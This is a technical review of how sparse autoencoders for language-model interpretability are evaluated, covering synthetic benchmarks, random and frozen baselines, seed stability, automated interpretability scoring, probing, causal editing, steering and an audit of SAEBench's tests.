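For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and $k = 20$, $b^2$ is about 0.078, which gives an explained variance of 63%. The three failed SAEs scored only about four percentage points higher. Their explained variance was therefore poor for this setting, but seeing that requires a calculated or measured baseline. The result strongly supports reporting a random dictionary's explained variance alongside the SAE's, but gives weaker support to the claim that good reconstruction often hides a failed dictionary.

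### Results on SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded than the 100-dimensional test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, so $K \ln(N/K)$ is only about 210. A feature's closest neighbour has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, compared with about 0.36 in the 100-dimensional test. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to be as crowded as the benchmark's data. The benchmark also adds correlations between features and a hierarchy in which specific features fire only when a more general one does.

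Even on this benchmark, no SAE recovered the features perfectly. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAEs scored 0.88, while linear probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.97, so the activations contain enough information to detect the features more reliably than the SAEs do. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the SAEs had no labels and only a quarter as many latents as there were features.

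*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four designs on this benchmark, with the settings from its own synthetic experiment. "Similarity" is the average highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions:

| Design, L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

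Explained variance ranks these four SAEs in the same order as similarity does, so it was a good guide in this case. Matryoshka comes last, although it matched the true features best in *SynthSAEBench*, which didn't test TopK. The two studies used different training settings and measured the match differently. A design's failure on synthetic data may therefore be partly due to how it was trained, and this could also apply to the three designs that failed in 100 dimensions.

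Known features also make it possible to test SAE benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* built an oracle, a perfect SAE whose latents are the true features and fire exactly when they should. The test that removes an unwanted concept from a classifier ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing was more reliable, since its scores generally rose with dictionary quality, but those scores could saturate. When a probe could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

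### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on real models against three baselines. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. The frozen-encoder SAE has fixed random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activations. Training sets only the latent's threshold and decoder direction. In the soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

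The main experiments use the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
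| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test tries to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there. The researchers also measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents and then predict from each description which passages would activate the latent. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

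The paper's introduction compares the baselines with trained SAEs on explained variance (0.79 for the baseline against 0.85 for the trained SAE), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the other three from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline came that close on all four metrics. Compared with trained SAEs, the soft-frozen SAE scored six points lower on probing, where guessing scores 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored 28 points lower on explained variance.

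Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than SAEs with largely random dictionaries in all 30 comparisons across three sites in two models. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the other 19 comparisons. The metrics respond to training, but the differences are much smaller than one would hope.

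Editing scores also need a baseline, because they average success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. An SAE that changes nothing can therefore score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test can hardly distinguish good SAEs from useless ones at that site. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.720, far above 0.5, so the soft-frozen SAE's equal score there is more informative.

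The formula for random dictionaries predicts the frozen decoder's explained variance quite well. With uniformly random directions, it gives 41% for the Gemma SAE (43% measured) and 30% for the Llama SAE (27% measured). The 57% in the table is higher because the researchers drew those directions to match the covariance of real activations.

### How much freedom a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, so it matters how random it really is. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the starting direction, the latent can move to

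$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction of length one perpendicular to $d_0$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose the feature as $u$ and raise the similarity to about 0.6, or thirty times the usual value.

The researchers calculated that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying close to any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. This correctly rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that is 0.6 aligned with it, which can still be useful for reconstruction. When 160 latents are active at once, their random parts mostly cancel, while their learned parts can add up.

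Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.734 when the limit was tightened to 0.9, and to 0.691 at 0.95. A decoder frozen at the same kind of random start reached only 0.430, so letting the decoder turn by at most 18 degrees added 26 points. Probing and editing scores fell much less, to 0.637 and 0.681.

The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 because of how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE trained. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. They suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, in which tiny adjustments to a random dictionary account for most of the SAE's performance. This explanation fits the early part of training, but the early results don't show where the directions end up.

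### Whether the SAE or the metric is at fault

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its February 2026 abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version concludes only that current metrics can't be used to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and it states that this is not a verdict against SAEs.

The frozen baselines better support the narrower conclusion. If a largely random SAE gets the same score as a trained one, the score isn't evidence that the trained SAE found real features, although the trained SAE may still have found them. Concluding that SAEs fail requires separate evidence, and the synthetic test provides only some, since TopK succeeded in one version of it.

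Even the narrower conclusion needs a qualification for interpretability and probing. Both metrics depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained in the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs. Such an SAE could learn to detect a concept perfectly and still have a nearly random decoder direction for it, in which case its high interpretability score would be correct. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two metrics, and it did clearly worse on interpretability.

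The frozen encoder kept more than 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in the probing test. This test searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best predicts a concept, and some of the 73,728 random projections will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A probing score therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

A different control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In another control, they kept the trained model but gave it a new random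 vector for every token, so even repeated words got unrelated vectors.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. Given text with some tokens marked, it then used each description to judge whether the latent had fired on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with random token vectors scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models, and often far lower for the control.

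Loss recovered is not useful in this comparison because a random transformer predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

The descriptions of these latents may well be accurate. A random transformer still turns each token into a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn easily described latents that each detect one word. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by measuring how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, these activations were concentrated on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which is consistent with those latents responding to more abstract properties. An interpretability score measures whether someone can describe a latent, so a description as simple as "fires on *train*" can get a full score even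 if it doesn't show what the model learned.

### Different seeds

If an SAE's latents reflect features of the language model, a second SAE trained from different random initial weights should find many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different seeds. They matched the latents one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

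Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens at an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 values reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

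For the latents that reached 0.7, these figures also count against the "lazy" hypothesis that ordinary training only slightly adjusts a random dictionary. If two runs learned the same feature but kept every direction within the soft-frozen limit, each latent would typically be 0.8 parts its own random start and 0.6 parts the feature, so their similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Latents that reached 0.7 must have moved much further than the limit allows.

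An unshared latent can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents generally had better interpretability scores, but some unshared ones also scored highly, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If a model has more features than the SAE has latents, each run may find a different selection of real features. A shared latent can also be wrong, because a latent that mixes two correlated features can reduce the error in every run.

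*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) studied individual latents across 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the test is easier to pass. It compares only decoder directions and requires a similarity of 0.7. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

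The group called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. Unstable latents fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones), so the group removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to explained variance and the language model's predictions. Two runs can therefore have nearly identical logged curves even though many of their less important latents differ.

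Unstable latents also tended to have simpler descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents. But their decoder directions were concentrated in a smaller subspace than those of stable latents, and this subspace was similar across seeds, so unstable latents weren't just noise. For example, if activations fill a plane fairly evenly, one run might cover it with three latents at 120 degrees to each other and another with the same three rotated by 60 degrees. The closest directions from the two runs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would match, although both runs had found the same plane. When Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with features confined to a small subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

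### More data

Most metrics improve early in training, which suggests that SAEs could be trained on much less data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, using four SAE designs on three language models. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, loss recovered was already close to its value at 500 million. Probing scores were also similar, while interpretability and editing scores rose in some cases and fell in others as the data increased.

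The latents themselves took longer to settle. By the same definition of "shared" that Paulo and Belrose used, these are the shares of latents that matched the 500-million-token version on Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Stopping the BatchTopK run when the loss-recovered metric levelled off would therefore have left a dictionary very different from the one that training on more data would have produced.

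Loss recovered understates the gap between the small runs and the full ones. For one ReLU SAE with roughly 1,000 latents active per token, it was 99.0% after 5 million tokens and 99.3% after 500 million. The metric uses zero ablation as its baseline, and almost any SAE in the residual stream scores highly against that. The SAE's increase in loss was 1.0% of the increase from zero ablation in the small run and 0.7% in the full run, a difference of about 40%.

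Some of the agreement in the matching figures may come from the two SAEs starting with the same random weights. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same latent number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely without that shared start. SAEs with different seeds might agree less. The highest achievable figure is also probably well below 100%, since Paulo and Belrose found only 42% of latents shared on Pythia after 8 billion tokens. The BatchTopK SAE's 29% may therefore be closer to the maximum than it seems.

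The choice of training data can also improve one score while worsening another. Ghosh's group compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. SAEs trained on the spread-out samples had better interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. The spread-out samples contained unusually long activation vectors, 29% longer than average in the smallest sample for Gemma, so they didn't represent the model's typical activations.

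Ghosh and colleagues also proved that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same latents as both datasets grow, if training finds an optimal solution and all optimal solutions contain the same directions. The second condition probably fails for the unstable latents in GPT-2, where different sets of directions seem to cover the same subspace about equally well. More data can't determine which set is right if the training loss doesn't favor any of them.

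## What to test besides the logged numbers

The logged curves can level off while the latents are still changing, so anyone who wants to use individual latents has to examine them directly. Researchers read examples of text that activates a latent, test written descriptions of latents, use latents to detect labelled concepts, edit latents to change the language model's answers, and rebuild activations from the descriptions alone. These checks test what a latent responds to and what it does, which the four logged metrics don't measure. The checks need controls because a bad SAE can score well on some of them.

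### Reading examples by hand

A person can pick live latents at random, read passages where each one fires, and write a short description of the pattern. The passages should cover the whole range of activation values, because a pattern in the strongest examples may not hold for the weaker ones. The person should then check whether the latent also fires on other text that fits the description.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) gives an example of a problem this last step can reveal. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who read only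 English examples would have thought "fires on living rooms" was an accurate description of the latent.

Reading 50 latents at a minute each takes about an hour but gives only a rough estimate. If 30 of them show a clear pattern, the share in the whole dictionary is probably between 46% and 74%. Comparing two SAEs this way would reliably reveal only differences of 20 points or more. Mixing in latents from an SAE with random weights, without telling the reader which are which, shows how often the reader finds patterns in latents that training never shaped.

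### Automated interpretability scores

A language model can read far more latents than a person can. Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini in SAEBench, in four steps:

1. They pick 1,000 live latents at random and run the SAE on 2 million tokens, cut into 128-token passages.
2. For each latent, they give the model passages where it fires, with the firing tokens marked, and the model writes a description.
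3. They shuffle 14 new passages without marks. Ten are random, two have the latent's highest activations, and two come from a draw that favours high activations.
4. They ask the model which of the 14 activate the latent, given only the description. The score is the share of correct answers.

The scores are easy to misread. If a latent is so rare that none of the ten random passages activates it, a judge that always answers "no" scores 71%. A score of 80% is then less than a third of the way from 71% to 100%.

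*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a more balanced test, with 50 passages that activate the latent at different strengths and 50 that don't, so guessing scores 50%. It also used fuzzing, in which the judge sees highlighted words and decides whether the latent fires on those words. This catches descriptions that identify the right passages but the wrong words. Describing and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. SAEBench's shorter test costs roughly $1.50 for 1,000 latents.

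A latent can score low because its description is wrong. Kantamneni's group found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Some latents are also easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. For this reason, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced intervention scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). This method tests whether a description matches how the model's output changes when someone alters the latent, and it explained latents that the usual scores missed.

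### Sparse probing

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. The tester takes labeled passages, such as biographies of nurses and of people in other jobs, and averages each latent's activation over each passage. The tester then trains a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages. With $k = 1$, a high score means that a single latent tracks the concept well.

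SAEBench's original version has 35 such tasks from five datasets. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all of its SAEs clearly beat the 65% achieved with single entries of the raw activation vector. But their scores fell in a narrow range, so the test didn't distinguish SAEs well. It also covers only labelled concepts, which are a tiny part of any dictionary.

### Causal editing

A latent can detect a concept without having a decoder direction that the language model uses. Causal editing tests that direction, for example by trying to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan. In the version that SAEBench adapted from the RAVEL benchmark, the tester encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a binary mask to select which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The tester then decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The score averages success at changing the target answer and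 at leaving other answers unchanged. A method that learned its own directions for each attribute scored 0.87, a useful upper reference point.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes an experiment that separates the encoder's contribution from the decoder's. It took a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent fired as before but wrote some other latent's direction. A second control had random weights and a threshold that gave the same L0:

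| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling ruins the decoder but leaves interpretability and probing scores unchanged, since both depend only on when latents fire. Explained variance would reveal the shuffling, so it is still worth logging. Without a control, the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 might look respectable. The editing scores fall below 0.5, the score for changing nothing, probably because such a poor reconstruction also changes answers that should stay the same.

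### Replacing latents with their explanations

An SAE's latents can be readable without explaining much of the model, and the reverse is also possible. Gao and colleagues tested both properties together. They predicted each latent's activation from its explanation alone, decoded the predictions into an activation vector, spliced that vector into GPT-2 small and measured the loss.

The explanations were token patterns instead of sentences. To build a pattern, the software takes a passage where the latent fires and finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the firing token, that still activates it to at least half the original strength. It then replaces each token in that stretch with padding, and if the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Some patterns worked well. For one latent, 97% of the firings the pattern predicted were real, and it found 56% of all real firings.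 For another, those figures were 6% and 5%.

If $s$ is the value predicted from the pattern and $a$ is the true activation, the group multiplied $s$ by

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

which gives the smallest squared error. Suppose a latent fires with a value of 2 on one "stop" in four, and its explanation predicts a value of 1 on all four. Then $c$ is 0.5, so the reconstruction uses 0.5 every time. The squared error is 3, compared with 4 if the latent were left out. An explanation that covers every real firing but is wrong three times out of four therefore recovers only a quarter of the latent's activity. The usual interpretability scores can be much kinder to such an explanation.

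At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these explanations preserved more of the model's performance than explanations based on pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser SAEs did better. Token patterns can't express abstract concepts, so the loss also reflects the limits of the explanations. Explanations written as sentences could express more, but a judge would have to make a prediction for every latent at every token. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, that is about 2.1 million predictions for one 128-token passage.

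### How well L0 predicts interpretability

Lower L0 often goes with more readable latents. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, token patterns described latents less well as L0 rose, although the latents became better at detecting labelled concepts until L0 approached the dimension of the activations. At similar L0, patterns for TopK latents correctly predicted more than 1.5 times the share of firings that patterns for ReLU latents did, with only slightly more false predictions.

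Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, showed that a change to the training loss can weaken the link with L0. Their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B tended to be less interpretable at an L0 of 128 than at 32. They then trained a single SAE to reconstruct each activation from its strongest latent alone, from its strongest two, and so on up to 128, averaging the errors:

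$$\frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. This SAE's automated interpretability score was almost the same at both L0 values, and its explained variance matched or beat that of the separately trained SAEs. A high L0 is therefore a reason to check interpretability, but it doesn't by itself show that interpretability is poor.

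### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards that latent's concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 values. A judge model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

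The group compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order on both measures, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if none are. Over all 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 (approx.) | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
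| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row has only 15 SAEs, and only the first row is clearly different from chance. The rows also mix three language models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between the models. Within single models, tau ranged from 0.22 to 0.46.

Steering was weak overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models, which leaves little room for a good SAE to stand out. The group then kept only latents that strongly changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40, and interpretability no longer predicted the improvement (tau was −0.069).

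Wang, Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the best steering latents, but their measurement doesn't quite support that. They used each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting score, so an SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. Comparing interpretability with the final steering scores would be more informative. The overall result is still a good reason to test steering directly, because an interpretability score predicts it only loosely.

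### The SAEBench audit

The choice of test also matters. In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six of SAEBench's tests, including spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The tester removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In TPP, the tester trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents most important to one classifier, and checks whether only that classifier gets worse.

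The audit first ran every test five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The audit then measured whether scores rose with the similarity between learned and true directions in 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data. Finally, it tested four quite different SAEs at 28 points during training and divided the spread between SAEs by the noise within each run. A ratio of 1 means the differences between the SAEs are no larger than the noise.

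| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true directions | Spread divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | – | – | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.004 | – | 5.4–6.6 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 | 4.2 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | – | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | – | 1.8 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
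| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |

The correlation for sparse probing comes from a synthetic version of the test, and the range for sae-probes covers several values of $k$. Interpretability and editing have no correlation listed because those tests need real language.

The audit recommends against using TPP and SCR. TPP's average score on the fixed SAE was 0.025, smaller than the difference needed for a reliable comparison, and its scores had no correlation with the truth. SCR's correlation was −0.64 with 500 latents removed, so better SAEs tended to score worse. It looks reasonable with ten removed, but its scores still fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. A falling score doesn't always mean the test is faulty, since SAEs with too low an L0 can drift away from the correct latents as they train. But SCR also ranked a perfect SAE below many trained ones, which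 training can't explain. Some of SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka SAEs came from these two tests, so that evidence is now weaker.

The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifier more carefully. But it was less reliable for SAEs that differed only slightly. The audit compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish the variants: the four reconstruction metrics, causal editing, and sae-probes with one or five latents. With 16 latents, a different variant scored highest on sae-probes for each seed.

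Explained variance and squared error had the same ratio, 14.2. Both distinguish runs far better than the tests that look at latents, which may explain why people rely on them. But a dictionary of mixed features can have consistently lower error than the correct one, so precision doesn't make these metrics valid. The other tests also agreed little with each other when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants, compared with 0.44 for the four different SAEs.

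### Losing to simple probes

All these tests compare SAEs with each other. Kantamneni's group asked whether an SAE helps with a practical task at all. For each of the 113 datasets, they trained some classifiers on raw activations from Gemma 2 9B and others on SAE latents. They then chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on new data. When they added SAE classifiers to five ordinary methods, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly.

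Researchers tested SAE classifiers in four settings where they expected SAEs to help. Using SAEs made no meaningful difference when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression when training data was mislabelled or the test text differed from the training text.

The group also showed how a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. Classifiers that used SAE latents at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the group let the baseline combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

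Prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than SAEs did in AxBench, a benchmark summarised in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority after such findings.

These comparisons show that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept should try logistic regression first. But doing worse in them doesn't prove that an SAE's latents are wrong. Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a classifier only slightly.

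### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that these contests test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Someone using a classifier or a prompt has to start with a concept, while an SAE provides a list of concepts to search. One of their examples is finding out what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks and have a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model directly.

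Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery. If a latent that seems to track protests predicts more clicks, researchers can label which headlines are about protests and test the link without the SAE. This catches false leads, but researchers can still miss a real link if more specific latents have absorbed part of a general concept, because the general concept's latent may then predict clicks too weakly for anyone to notice.

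Claims that an SAE helped discover something need baselines too. Kantamneni's group found a latent that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. This led them to a flaw in the dataset, where the AI text tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. But they could find the same flaw with ordinary logistic regression, by running the classifier on other text and looking at where it responded most. The SAE was mostly more convenient, because its latents already came with descriptions and examples. An SAE can also separate several independent patterns that a single classifier would blend.

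### An order of checks for one SAE

Someone with one trained SAE and one graphics card can start with the fastest tests and stop when the SAE fails at something the project needs. The times below are for SAEBench on an RTX 3090, with a 16,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

1. Measure the four logged metrics again on held-out text, at the passage length the project will use. This takes about 9 minutes. Then build the control with random weights and the same L0, which needs no training, and run it through every later test.
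2. Read 50 random live latents and the ten densest, including text that fits each description but might not activate the latent. This takes about an hour and can reveal faults that no score was designed to find.
3. Run sae-probes with one and five latents, and fit logistic regression to the raw activations on the same data. The original sparse probing takes 3 minutes after 15 minutes of setup, and sae-probes takes somewhat longer because it has more datasets.
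4. Score a few hundred latents automatically, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Read some of the lowest scorers to find out whether the latent or the description is at fault.
5. Test the decoder on the latents that matter to the project, by editing or steering with them and comparing the result with a plain prompt. SAEBench's full editing test takes 45 minutes plus 45 of setup, and its datasets are specific to Gemma 2 2B, so users of other models need a small test of their own.
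6. If the project depends on a general latent firing every time its concept appears, run the absorption test, which takes 26 minutes plus 33 of setup.

For a discovery project, steps 2 and 4 matter most, and the time saved on editing is better spent labelling data to check what the latents suggest. For detection or steering, the project can end early if step 3 or 5 shows that a simple probe or a prompt is already good enough.
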